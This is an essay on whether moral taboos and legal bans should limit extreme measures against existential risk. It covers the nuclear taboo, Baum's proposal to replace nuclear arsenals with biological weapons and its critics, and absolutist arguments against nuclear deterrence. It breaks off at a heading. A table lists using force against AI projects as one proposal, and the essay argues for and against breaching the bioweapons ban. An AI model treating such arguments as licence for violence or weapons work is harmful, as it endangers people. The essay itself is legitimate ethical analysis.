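# Should Moral Taboos Limit What Is Done to Reduce Existential Risk?

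## The question, and the terms needed to discuss it

Some proposals for reducing the risk of human extinction would break prohibitions that nearly everyone accepts. One is that nuclear-armed states should replace their warheads with biological weapons. Burning cities in a nuclear war could send enough soot into the upper atmosphere to cause a nuclear winter, years of cold and darkness that ruin harvests across the world. Biological weapons would not start these fires, so states might be able to keep threatening one another with less risk of human extinction. But governments outlawed biological weapons decades ago, and most people find them loathsome. Anyone who takes the proposal seriously has to decide how much weight to give that prohibition when humanity's survival may depend on breaking it.

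Proposals to kill civilians, start a war or watch everyone at all times raise the same difficulty. Each involves an extreme measure, meaning an action that is intended to reduce existential risk but that morality, law or strong custom would ordinarily forbid.

### Existential risk

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He applied it to a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom called such disasters endurable, but added that this does not necessarily make them acceptable.

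Under the second half of the definition, an extreme measure such as a world police state set up to prevent extinction could itself be an existential catastrophe if it never ended.

Extinction may count as worse than any other disaster with a very high death toll because it would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive and also prevent every later generation. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. If 1 per cent of today's population survived, some eighty million people could rebuild, and humanity might continue for a very long time.

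How much this adds depends on what one thinks the living owe to people who do not yet exist. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter greatly or most when deciding what to do now, think it adds an enormous amount. Others give little weight to merely possible people but can still regard extinction as the worst of disasters. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord set out five moral grounds for concern, and the future was only one of them. The others included the people now living and humanity's past.

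### Taboo, law and constraint

People often call an act "forbidden" without saying whether they mean by a taboo, a law or a moral constraint. A taboo is a shared social prohibition so strong that even proposing the act brings wide condemnation. Whether a taboo exists is a fact about a society, which one establishes by looking at what people do, say and refuse to discuss. To establish a legal ban, one reads the treaty or statute and checks whom it binds. A constraint is a moral prohibition on a kind of act that holds even when the act would produce the better outcome. Rawling's *Deontology*, a short introduction to the subject, uses killing to show how demanding this is. Under a constraint against intentionally killing the innocent, you may not kill one innocent person even if that is the only way to stop other people from killing many more. Establishing that a constraint exists takes moral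 argument, since no survey or treaty can do it.

The three usually overlap, which is why people run them together. Nuclear weapons show how they can separate.

*A legal ban without a taboo.* The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most states to acquire nuclear weapons, but allows Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States to keep theirs until complete disarmament. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald notes that the social prohibition on these weapons does not fully extend to owning them or openly preparing to use them, and contrasts this with the Hindu taboo on eating beef. A state that built a bomb in breach of the treaty would be breaking the law to acquire a weapon that five governments openly possess.

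*A taboo without a clear legal ban.* A nuclear strike on a warship far out at sea would break the taboo, which has come to cover nuclear weapons of every size and purpose, but its legal status is less clear. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found the use of nuclear weapons "generally" unlawful but could not reach a definite conclusion about extreme self-defence with a state's survival at stake. Tannenwald adds that an attack on ships at sea, or on troops in an isolated place, would not necessarily violate the laws of war. The usual moral objection, that nuclear weapons kill civilians and cause excessive destruction, is also weakest in such cases, so the taboo may forbid something that no constraint forbids.

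The law has changed since she wrote. Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) quotes the United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty, in force since January 2021, bans developing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, but it binds only the states that join it. It has 75 parties, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The legal position of the warship's attacker is therefore much the same as before.

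*A constraint without a taboo.* Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening an unacceptable response. Nuclear deterrence is the official policy of several governments, and people can defend it without losing their careers. *The Delusion of Strategic Stability in a Nuclear World*, a 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, nonetheless condemns it as immoral even supposing that it prevents major war for the rest of the century, which the writer does not believe. This objection has the form of a constraint because it rejects the means even when the good outcome is granted.

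These distinctions determine what an argument can establish. An extreme measure may be wrong even if the disgust people feel at it is mere habit. The existence of a treaty doesn't settle whether governments should amend it. And a taboo that rests on confused reasons may do so much good that weakening it would be reckless.

### The nuclear taboo, and what explains non-use

The nuclear taboo is the standard example of a prohibition that may have helped prevent catastrophe. Tannenwald defines it as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons. She distinguishes the taboo, which is a belief about what is right, from the record of non-use, because a country might leave its weapons unused for decades through luck or for lack of a suitable target.

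American leaders in the 1950s did not expect a taboo against using nuclear weapons. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that their use would be accepted throughout the world as soon as people could get them. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, thought that tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones meant for the battlefield, would inevitably gain "conventional" status. In Tannenwald's account, a popular anti-nuclear movement, the United Nations and states without the bomb pushed against this acceptance, while the US government steadily resisted them because it wanted to remain free to use the weapons. Cold War politics also helped the taboo develop, but the superpowers did not reach a stalemate until the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had begun to form.

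On this account, the taboo gets its force partly from its simplicity. It covers any use of nuclear weapons, so nobody has to argue about yields or targets, and people expect that breaking it will have unimaginable consequences. Treaties and pledges increase the number of forums in which a government would have to defend using the weapons.

The rival explanation is that leaders have held back because they feared nuclear retaliation. Tannenwald judged this "either wrong or incomplete" in her 1999 article *The Nuclear Taboo*, and her 2007 book of the same name sets out the cases it leaves unexplained. For about ten years after 1945, the United States had first a nuclear monopoly and then an overwhelming advantage. It used no nuclear weapons in Vietnam, in Afghanistan or in either war against Iraq. Britain used none in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without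 using any. Tannenwald's first example is the 1991 Gulf War, when a small nuclear weapon used against Iraqi troops in the desert would have had military value and killed few civilians, and Iraq could not have replied in kind.

Defenders of the rival explanation can broaden it to include other reasons for restraint. A leader who attacks a state without nuclear weapons may fear that state's nuclear-armed ally, or may worry that breaking the tradition would make other countries readier to use the weapons later. Sometimes a conventional attack is more effective. These replies have some force, but they make the two explanations harder to separate, because a leader who holds back for fear of the world's condemnation is acting out of self-interest and also responding to a taboo that other people hold.

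A further difficulty, which Tannenwald acknowledges, is that the causes of an event that did not happen are very hard to isolate. The great powers also fought no conventional wars with one another in these decades, so perhaps a general aversion to major war explains why they did not use nuclear weapons, as the scholars James Lee Ray and John Mueller have each suggested. Tannenwald answers that fear of retaliation explains non-use least well in smaller, lopsided wars. She thinks the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, but says it may not account for most of non-use.

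The war in Ukraine has added an ambiguous case. Melissa Parke (2026), who campaigns for the ban treaty, points out in *Ukraine and Iran Wars Expose the Flaws in Nuclear Deterrence* that Ukraine has struck deep inside Russia, and has even hit nuclear bombers, without a nuclear response. Parke takes this as evidence that nuclear weapons fail to deter. The strikes do count against the belief that nuclear weapons prevent conventional attacks, but they are weaker evidence about why Russia held back. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, which fits the taboo explanation, but Russia also had to consider how Ukraine's nuclear-armed partners would react.

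Two facts limit how much anyone should rely on the taboo. First, it has to be maintained. Tannenwald counts arms control agreements among its supports, and nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026) reports that the New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026 with no successor, which left their strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972. "Hard-won norms are eroding," the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that April, according to Anews' *UN chief calls for ending collective amnesia at key global nuclear conference* (2026). Second, no nuclear-armed state has yet had to choose between using its weapons and being destroyed, which would be the taboo's hardest test. Survey experiments on how firmly the public holds the taboo have given mixed results. The historical record therefore supports the claim that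 a prohibition can restrain governments when the temptation is moderate, whereas extreme measures belong to situations in which the temptation, or the need, is as great as it could be.

### Three moral positions

Suppose an extreme measure would make extinction less likely. Moral philosophers give three main answers to the question of whether this could justify the measure.

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends, in the end, only on outcomes. A consequentialist has no objection in principle to any kind of act, even killing innocent people, if every alternative would turn out worse. Many consequentialists still support strict rules and taboos because they expect people to do more harm by calculating case by case than by following the rules.

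Absolutism is the view that nobody may break certain constraints, whatever the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) links it with Immanuel Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". The saying was rhetorical when Kant wrote it, but given existential risk, an absolutist may literally have to accept the world perishing.

Threshold deontology is the view that constraints bind until the harm to be prevented passes some very high level, beyond which consequences determine what is right. In the same encyclopedia's example, a threshold deontologist might forbid torturing one innocent person to save two lives but permit it to save a thousand. Critics ask why the line should fall at any particular number.

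Human extinction seems to pass any threshold a person could name. If the choice were between one forbidden act and the certain death of everyone, consequentialists and threshold deontologists would allow the act, and only absolutists would refuse. But real proposals would almost always just make extinction somewhat less likely, usually while causing a harm that is much more certain. Comparing the two requires the concept of expected value.

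### Expected value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, describes one common form of consequentialism as the view that the right action is the one with the highest expected value.

Here is a small example with invented figures. The chance of extinction this century is 2 per cent, and an extreme measure would lower it to 1.9 per cent. The difference is one in a thousand, or 0.001. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the measure saves

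0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 lives in expectation.

If the measure is certain to kill one million people, its expected net gain is seven million lives. But if the estimate is ten times too high and the true reduction is 0.0001, the measure saves only 800,000 lives in expectation, fewer than the million it kills. An error of that size is modest for a guess of this kind, which can't be checked against past human extinctions because there have been none.

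The result changes again if we also count a hundred billion future people who would live only if humanity survived. The smaller reduction is then worth 10.8 million lives (0.0001 × 108 billion). If the assumed future population is large enough, almost any present harm looks small beside a tiny reduction in risk. Longtermists have to decide whether to accept that conclusion, and their critics treat it as a reason to distrust the method.

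An absolutist can ignore the arithmetic, since no number of lives saved would make the act permissible. A threshold deontologist has to decide which number to compare with the threshold, and the choice is awkward. In the example, eight billion lives are at stake, but the measure has a one in a thousand chance of making any difference, so it saves eight million lives in expectation.

### The cases

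Most work on existential risk breaks no prohibition. The six proposals below are exceptions, and each sets a different prohibition against a different danger.

| Proposal | What it would breach | Danger it is meant to reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Replace nuclear weapons with biological ones | The ban on biological weapons | Nuclear winter |
| Threaten to destroy cities in reply to an attack | The prohibition on killing civilians | Nuclear war |
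| Attack the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal | The prohibition on starting a war | A later and far worse war |
| Use nuclear explosives against an asteroid | The ban on nuclear explosions in space | An impact |
| Watch everyone at all times | Privacy and political liberty | Technologies that let a few people cause a catastrophe |
| Use force to stop certain AI projects | The prohibition on violence against people and property at peace | Loss of control over advanced AI |

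The cases are deliberately varied, because a verdict drawn from only one could depend entirely on some peculiarity of its prohibition. Exploding a nuclear device near an asteroid, for instance, might breach a treaty without harming anybody, while a threat against cities puts millions of civilians at risk under a policy that governments publicly defend. Some of the proposals came from scholars, some from governments able to carry them out, and some from private individuals who held no office.

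## Replacing nuclear weapons with biological ones to avoid nuclear winter

In March 2015 Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, asked whether nuclear-armed states could deter one another without large nuclear arsenals. His paper *Winter-Safe Deterrence* compared the alternatives and found non-contagious biological weapons to be among the most promising. He summarised the idea in a column for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine read well beyond specialists. Within days, experts on biological disarmament were attacking the column online.

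### How a nuclear war would cool the planet

Burning cities and industrial areas give off black smoke. Enough heat can carry it above the clouds into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. It then spreads around the world and takes ten to twenty years to come down. The smoke absorbs sunlight, which makes the ground below colder, darker and drier. It also warms the stratosphere, which destroys ozone and lets more ultraviolet radiation through. The damage depends mainly on how much smoke reaches the stratosphere, and therefore on what burns. Nuclear tests never caused a nuclear winter because governments held them in remote places or at high altitude, where there was little to set alight.

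Researchers have most often studied a war in which India and Pakistan each drop 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs on the other's cities, producing about five million tonnes of smoke. Baum collected the estimates available in 2015. The world would cool by about 1.25°C within a year and still be about 0.5°C colder than normal a decade later. Crop yields in China and the American Midwest would fall by 10 to 30 per cent. The physician Ira Helfand considered what the lost harvests would mean for people who were already malnourished, and calculated that at least two billion people would be at risk of starvation. He left out epidemics and further wars. For a war between the United States and Russia with about 4,000 weapons, the estimates were 150 million tonnes of smoke and 8°C of cooling. By comparison, the eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815 cooled the world by about 0.5°C and caused serious food shortages.

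More recent estimates are about as grim. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) report in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* that several modelling groups have found similar climate effects. In the smaller war, world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans would drop by about 12 per cent in the first year, and famine could threaten one to two billion people. In the larger war, about six billion would starve, assuming that international trade stops and each country gives full rations to as many people as it can feed and nothing to the rest. Robock and Xia did some of this modelling, so they are defending their own work, but they also point out that it omits ruined infrastructure, lost fertiliser supplies and social breakdown, all of which would make things worse.

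Ultraviolet radiation looks like a much smaller direct threat to people than famine. According to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), the India–Pakistan war would cause 5,300 to 9,800 extra skin cancer deaths in the first 10 to 15 years, and up to 75,000 over the following century. Nobody has yet worked out how the radiation would affect crops and animals.

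Scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. At the request of Congress, the US National Academies reviewed the evidence. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found major uncertainties at every stage between the explosions and their effects on society, and recommended that US agencies organise systematic comparisons between models. When committee members presented the report, they asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. Much of the uncertainty concerns the fires. Climate models can show fairly well what smoke does once it is in the stratosphere, but nobody knows how much of a modern city would burn or how much of its smoke would rise that far. A United Nations panel is due to publish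 a study in 2027.

A famine could also be catastrophic without being existential. If six billion people starved, about two billion would be left, and Robock has said he expects survivors, especially in Australia and New Zealand. Baum conceded that the studies of the smaller war did not point directly to a permanent collapse of civilization. He was concerned about the indirect effects they left out, such as disease and further conflict, and about whether the survivors could ever rebuild. In *The Risk of Nuclear Winter* (2015), he wrote that "nobody knows" how severe the human consequences would be.

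### A limit of fifty weapons, and what might replace the rest

Baum proposed that the world should have no more than about 50 Hiroshima-sized nuclear weapons, half the number used in the India–Pakistan scenario. He chose this limit as a precaution rather than deriving it from a known danger point. He argued that even a small probability of permanent collapse is a large risk, so governments should start from a low limit and raise it only if research shows that a higher one is safe. Earlier proposals allowed many more weapons. In 1989 Richard Turco and Carl Sagan suggested at most a few hundred warheads on each side, and in 2012 Robock and Brian Toon suggested about 200 each for the United States and Russia.

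Baum acknowledged that even a war fought with 50 weapons could set off a new arms race and then a larger war. Foreign Policy In Focus' *What if nuclear war no longer resulted in nuclear winter* called it "disturbing" that Baum would let the number of weapons rise again once the climate risk was better understood.

When Baum wrote, the world had about 16,000 nuclear weapons. It now has roughly 12,000, which is 240 times his limit, according to the March 2025 count that Robock and colleagues use. They describe the total as growing.

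Baum thought that governments would refuse cuts on this scale as long as they relied on nuclear deterrence. He therefore looked for a military force that today's nuclear-armed states would judge an adequate deterrent and that would keep the world safe from nuclear winter or any other global catastrophe.

The first condition is demanding because an adversary must know that the weapon exists, have no good defence against it and be unable to destroy it in a surprise attack. Baum added that a new deterrent should ideally not encourage more countries to arm themselves, shift power away from the nuclear-armed states or make the world less stable, although he was willing to accept some of this to end the risk of nuclear winter. He then considered the candidates, mostly setting aside whether they were politically acceptable.

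| Class of weapon | Baum's verdict | His main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Small nuclear arsenals | Useful as one part of a mixed deterrent | On their own, too few to deter, and a tempting target for a first strike |
| Conventional forces | Always important, but limited | They do harm gradually, so small wars might become more frequent |
| Fast long-range conventional missiles | Able to deter lesser aggression | A country might mistake them for a nuclear attack |
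| Neutron bombs, which release more radiation and less blast and heat | Among the most promising for threatening populations | States might use them in ways that start fires, and shelters offer protection |
| Chemical weapons | Safe from global catastrophe, but less promising than non-contagious biological weapons | A treaty bans them, and people can protect themselves |
| Contagious biological weapons | Rejected | They could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear winter |
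| Non-contagious biological weapons | Among the most promising for threatening populations | A treaty bans them, and more countries and groups might seek them |
| Cyber weapons | Not promising | A threat loses its force once the target knows what to protect |
| Nuclear weapons used to disable electrical equipment | Most promising for threatening infrastructure | The effects on society could be harsh, and few people have studied them |

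Baum hoped that threats to infrastructure would be enough, and he expected states to combine several kinds of weapon. In *On winter-safe deterrence and biological weapons*, part of the Bulletin's online debate on the proposal, he regretted that the discussion had turned into a choice between nuclear and biological weapons. His own column was partly responsible, because it had named non-contagious biological weapons as one of only two viable alternatives and left out most of the paper's reservations.

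### A ban as one cost among others

Baum's moral argument, like other longtermist arguments, begins with future generations. He stressed that they cannot vote, trade or deter anyone, so they depend entirely on what living people do for them. He argued that the benefits states get from large nuclear arsenals are very small compared with the harm of a permanent collapse of civilization.

Baum applied the same comparison to the bans on biological and chemical weapons. He ranked these treaties among the international community's greatest successes, but argued that nuclear weapons can be even worse than the weapons the treaties forbid. In the Bulletin debate, he said he would accept serious damage to the treaty system to avoid a global catastrophe, unless that damage could itself lead to one. He therefore weighed the harm of breaking the ban, however serious, against other harms, rather than treating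 the ban as absolute. He still called deterrence based on mass destruction immoral, said he would prefer states to give it up, and described his proposal as second best.

Leaders have been very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and they might use less destructive ones more readily. By the same reasoning as before, Baum preferred more frequent, smaller wars to a lower chance of one war from which humanity might never recover, because civilization could carry on after the smaller ones. Many people will find this conclusion hard to accept, and Baum admitted that it would be little comfort to those who died in the smaller wars.

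Some invented figures show what this judgement depends on. Suppose the new weapons led to wars that killed an extra 100,000 people a year on average. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the switch breaks even when it lowers the annual chance of a war that kills everyone by

100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000125, or 1 in 80,000.

Nobody can say whether the real reduction would be larger or smaller than that. Anyone who also counts future generations, as Baum does, will accept the extra wars for a far smaller reduction. But the calculation assumes that small wars would not escalate. States would still have some nuclear weapons and would know how to build more, so a war that began with the substitutes could become the kind of nuclear war they were meant to prevent.

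Baum saw a similar danger in lifting the stigma on biological weapons. More countries and armed groups might want them, and work on non-contagious weapons might make the development of contagious ones more likely, which he had rejected because they could cause a global catastrophe. He conceded that these risks might be so large that the world would be better off living with the risk of nuclear winter. In that case, the taboo could be worth keeping even for someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe. He left the question open, and in the Bulletin debate he discouraged governments from acting on his idea until researchers had analysed it more thoroughly.

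### The parody and the treaty

The angriest reply was *Nuclear outrage!* (2015), a post on the Arms Control Law blog by Jean Pascal Zanders, an independent disarmament researcher. He began with the number of people infectious disease kills each year, said humanity had a moral duty to consider drastic measures, and suggested using small nuclear devices to wipe out epidemics where they start. He used Baum's phrasing to praise nuclear weapons treaties, then explained why an epidemic could be worse. He then told readers that if they were outraged, they now understood his reaction to Baum.

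The parody shows that the form of the argument proves little, because almost any forbidden act looks reasonable beside a large enough disaster if nobody asks whether the act would work or whether something else would work better. Bombing an outbreak is absurd because it would kill the people who need help when doctors have other ways to contain disease. Baum went beyond this form of argument by comparing nine kinds of weapon and listing other ways to reduce the risk, including better relations between nuclear-armed states and preparations to feed people through a nuclear winter. The parody therefore does not refute his moral premise, but it shows how much depends on the practical comparison.

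Zanders's legal argument was more specific. Brett Edwards, a researcher at the University of Bath, summarised the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as forbidding states to develop, produce, stockpile or use these weapons under any circumstances. The convention covers every pathogen, contagious or not, and states may work with pathogens only for the peaceful purposes that Article I permits. Zanders wrote that the member states have made it abundantly clear over the years that deterrence is not one of those purposes.

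Unlike the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention makes no exception for any state. A state that wanted to adopt Baum's supposedly safer weapons would therefore have to break the treaty, withdraw from it or persuade the other members to rewrite its central rule. The Convention had 173 member states on its fortieth anniversary in March 2015, according to Arms Control Law's *BTWC @ 40* (2015). Baum's column came out two and a half weeks before the anniversary, and he later said he would have phrased things differently had he known about it.

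If biological weapons could save civilization, the treaty's members would still have a strong reason to amend it. But Zanders established that allowing these weapons would mean giving up the whole ban. Baum never called for repeal, but he did not tell readers of his column that his suggestion implied it.

Most policy work on the subject aims to strengthen the ban. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, has commissioned essays on how to discourage governments from seeking biological weapons while reinforcing the Convention's norms. The European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction rethinking responses to biological threats* urges states to use the Convention's existing procedures to address any suspicions about one another.

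### Whether the weapons would deter

Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, contributed to the debate in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He set law and morality aside and argued that biological weapons could not serve Baum's purpose.

Deterrence requires a government to be confident that it can inflict unacceptable damage in reply to an attack. Nuclear weapons destroy instantly and predictably, but the effects of biological weapons are delayed and vary with circumstances, and no state has enough experience with them to know what they would achieve. People can also protect themselves before a biological attack and get treatment after it, whereas nothing offers effective protection from a nuclear explosion. Even the hope of limiting the damage in this way would make a well-prepared country less deterred by the threat.

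An attacker needs surprise to get around these defences, so it has to keep its programme secret. But a deterrent works only if the other side knows about it. A government that described its weapons convincingly enough to frighten an adversary would also reveal what to prepare for and admit to breaking international law. During the Cold War the superpowers could show off their nuclear forces because doing so didn't help the other side defend itself. Secrecy is also hard to keep. Koblentz pointed to defectors who had revealed what they knew of the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes.

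Baum had already identified defences as a serious drawback in his paper and warned that they would favour whoever attacked first, so the weapons were doubtful from the start by his own criteria. Two other contributors, Martin Furmanski and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, shared the criticism. Baum accepted it and asked whether advances in technology might change the assessment.

The critics disagreed about how hard biological weapons are to develop. Gigi Kwik Gronvall of the UPMC Center for Health Security thought that most countries were capable of developing them, which suggests that they could spread quickly once the ban weakened. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described how states and armed groups had repeatedly tried and failed. Baum noticed the conflict and said he could not resolve it. The answer affects how dangerous lifting the ban would be, but either answer counts against the proposal. If the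 weapons are easy to make, many countries could acquire them, and if they are hard to make, they are an unlikely replacement for nuclear arsenals.

Gronvall (2015), in *Deterring conflict, getting to zero*, raised a more basic difficulty. Baum's argument requires states to replace their nuclear weapons, but she predicted that they would keep them and add another weapon of mass destruction. Trading nuclear weapons for biological ones would require a negotiated agreement, and inspectors would find it harder to check a limit on biological weapons than one on nuclear weapons. If she was right, breaking the ban on biological weapons would create a new danger and leave the nuclear one in place.

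She preferred measures that break no taboo, such as storing warheads apart from their missiles, which makes an accidental launch less likely. Baum could reply that governments have been slow to adopt these too. He had written that switching would be pointless if it took longer than disarmament, and disarmament has looked even slower since New START expired. This prospect makes some alternative to present arsenals more desirable, but it is no reason to think biological weapons would be the right one.

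### Whether to publish such a proposal

Edwards was less hostile than Zanders. In *The "false allure" of biological weapons deterrence* (2015), he defended Baum against readers who thought Baum had promoted biological weapons uncritically. He described the paper as a thought experiment about a situation so terrible that even the most repugnant acts might become justifiable, and saw no reason an academic journal should not have published it. But he objected to the column, which presented the same idea to the public almost without qualification. He wanted the Bulletin to label such articles as controversial thought exercises that go against the prevailing view of specialists.

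He worried that the idea might appeal to the public or to military planners. The features that make biological weapons abominable may also make them attractive, and Baum himself had argued that the extra fear they cause would make them a stronger deterrent. But Edwards thought the controversy had done some good. Specialists had spent so long on how to prohibit biological weapons that they had often neglected to explain why, and Baum had forced them to explain. Zanders blamed the Bulletin's editors more harshly and suspected the magazine welcomed the controversy because it brought visitors to the website.

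Baum replied that he had considered censoring himself, but published because he thought staying silent was riskier. Without open discussion, he thought, the world might drift into a nuclear catastrophe that such discussion could have helped prevent. On his Debate Page, where he collected the responses, he added that harsh reactions to controversial ideas will push people towards safer, less innovative ones, and society may miss solutions to major problems.

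Both sides have a point, and much depends on what an author discloses. Technical instructions help anyone who already wants a weapon, and a later rebuttal can't undo that. But other people can answer an argument for wanting the weapon, as Koblentz did nine days after the column appeared, though a rebuttal may not reach everyone who read the original. With Edwards's label, the column's readers would at least have known that a dispute existed, and Baum would have been almost as free to make his case.

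The academic debate continued more calmly in Contemporary Security Policy, the journal that had published the paper, with a symposium in August 2015. Christian Enemark wrote "Discontent with winter-safe deterrence", Zanders wrote "Denying disarmament", and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London research institute, wrote "Nuclear winter-safe and sound in the snow globe". In his reply, *Winter-safe deterrence as a practical contribution to reducing nuclear winter risk* (2015), Baum thanked them and said the discussion had helped him refine parts of the concept. The journal later shortlisted his original paper for its prize for the best article of the year, so the taboo had not prevented the idea from being published or made Baum an outcast.

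### What changed Baum's mind

On his Debate Page, Baum wrote that the discussion had produced several reasons why non-contagious biological weapons were "not so promising after all". He did not say which reasons had persuaded him, but his earlier replies suggest they were the practical objections rather than the international ban. He told Koblentz and the others who doubted the weapons' military value that their points were "well taken". When Gronvall appealed to the ban, he answered that he would still choose to avoid global catastrophe.

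The two are harder to separate than this suggests, because the taboo is part of why the weapons would make a poor deterrent. Koblentz wrote that states hide biological weapons programmes for legal and moral reasons as well as strategic ones. If the treaty and the stigma disappeared, a government could announce its weapons without disgrace, but it would still lose the advantage of surprise. The taboo probably also improved scrutiny of the proposal. Experts on biological weapons might never have read a paper about nuclear winter if its conclusion had not appalled them.

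Anyone who regards the ban as a moral constraint will think Baum reached the right conclusion for a reason that might not last. If new technology made biological weapons reliable deterrents, his premise would support them again, and the danger of spreading them would be the only remaining objection. A consequentialist would accept this, since on that view the verdict should change when the facts do. Nobody in the debate found a version of the proposal that would clearly have made the world safer by breaking the ban, and Baum never had to make the choice he said he would make.

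## Threatening to kill civilians in order to prevent nuclear war

Baum's proposal would have kept the threat to kill civilians, but with a different weapon. If nuclear deterrence failed and a government carried out its threat, most of the dead would be civilians. Philosophers and theologians have argued about such threats since the 1950s. This is the longest-running dispute over whether the ban on killing innocent people still holds when the stakes are highest.

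### Anscombe and the case for absolutism

In 1956 Oxford University decided to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who as president had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe tried to stop it and explained why in a pamphlet, *Mr. Truman's Degree* (1956). She wrote that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder.

Anscombe meant each part of that sentence strictly. She counted people as innocent if they were neither fighting nor supplying fighters with the means to fight. A farmer whose wheat may feed soldiers is innocent, while a soldier asleep in camp is not, even if he is a blameless conscript. She also distinguished the deaths an attacker intends from those he only foresees. An air force that bombs a munitions factory as carefully as it can will certainly kill some civilians, but she called this murder only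 if the target itself includes large numbers of innocent people, as a city does. She thought pacifism harmful because people who believe that all war is evil, and then fight anyway, stop caring whom they kill.

Anscombe's opponents asked whether she would refuse to boil one baby if that would save a thousand people, or a million, from some frightful disaster. She conceded that, given the conditions, the atomic bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives. But she argued that the Allies had created those conditions by insisting on unconditional surrender although they knew that Japan wanted to negotiate, which left them with a choice between the bombs and an invasion.

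That reply works well against a government that created its own dilemma, but less well when the government inherited it, as when a president takes office facing a rival's arsenal. In a true dilemma, the absolutist must refuse to do what is forbidden and accept the consequences. Anscombe accepted this. Her 1958 essay "Modern Moral Philosophy", which coined the term "consequentialism", lists acts that the Jewish and Christian tradition forbids whatever the consequences. The list, as quoted in *(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions* (2019), includes killing the innocent "for any purpose, however good".

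Absolutists have several reasons for refusing to murder civilians even when refusing could lead to far more deaths. First, if an enemy destroys a city because a government refused to commit murder, the enemy is responsible for those killings, not the government. Second, murdered civilians suffer the same wrong whether their deaths benefit ten people or ten million. Third, officials who know that they are forbidden to massacre civilians have to look harder for alternatives, as Anscombe's account of 1945 illustrates. Extinction poses the greatest challenge to the second argument, because a person whom the absolutist refuses to kill would usually gain many years of life, but would die anyway if the refusal led to everyone's death.

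Anscombe said little about deterrence. Some people praised the stockpiling of atomic weapons because it would make nations afraid to go to war, but she saw no good reason to expect that fear to last long. Seventy years without a nuclear war count somewhat against her prediction. Her definition of murder also doesn't cover successful threats, since they kill nobody.

### The duty to disarm

Three Catholic philosophers tried to close the gap. John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez (1987), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, condemned the threat itself. Their argument has six steps:

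1. It is always wrong to intend to kill innocent people.
2. Someone who resolves to kill them if a certain thing happens already has that intention, even if he hopes that it never happens.
3. Western deterrence depends on a resolve to kill millions of enemy civilians if deterrence fails.
4. Deterrence is therefore wrong now, while nobody is dying.
5. No good result can justify it.
6. Western states must give it up, even if their enemies do not.

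They took the Soviet threat seriously. Their starting dilemma, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, was that common morality "requires the West to oppose the Soviets" but also forbids intending to kill innocents. They still concluded, in the words of Peace Magazine's *The Crime of Deterrence*, that "unilateral disarmament is a moral duty".

Most attempts to escape the conclusion attack the third step. One is that a government might be bluffing and not intend to carry out its threat. But crews train to launch, planners choose targets, and voters and legislators support a policy they believe is real, so a president's private decision never to fire would not remove everyone else's intention. Another is that a government might threaten only military targets. *Deterrence and Deontology* argues persuasively that nearly every realistic use of nuclear weapons would either fail to spare civilians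 or cause destruction out of proportion to its purpose, and that a threat of limited use frightens an enemy mainly because the war might escalate.

The fifth step rests partly on the claim by Finnis, Boyle and Grisez that life, freedom, justice and the other basic human goods cannot be measured in a common unit. On their view, nobody can weigh the lives that a nuclear war would take against the freedom that Soviet rule would destroy and find out which outcome is worse. Anyone who calls deterrence "the lesser evil" is therefore claiming to have made a calculation that no one can make. They made the same objection to opponents of nuclear weapons who called deterrence the greater evil.

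This claim about value is plausible for a choice between war and tyranny, which damage different things, but less plausible for extinction. If everyone dies, there is no life, freedom or justice left, and an outcome that is worse in every respect is worse overall, even without a common unit of value. The claim therefore gives absolutists little help where the stakes are highest, and they have to rely on the first step, the prohibition itself. James Turner Johnson, a historian of just war thinking, criticized them on this point. In a review of the book, *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, he accused them of merging a rule that developed historically and for prudent reasons with an absolute command not to kill the innocent. He found the argument compelling within its own framework but thought it was wrong.

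### Kavka's paradox

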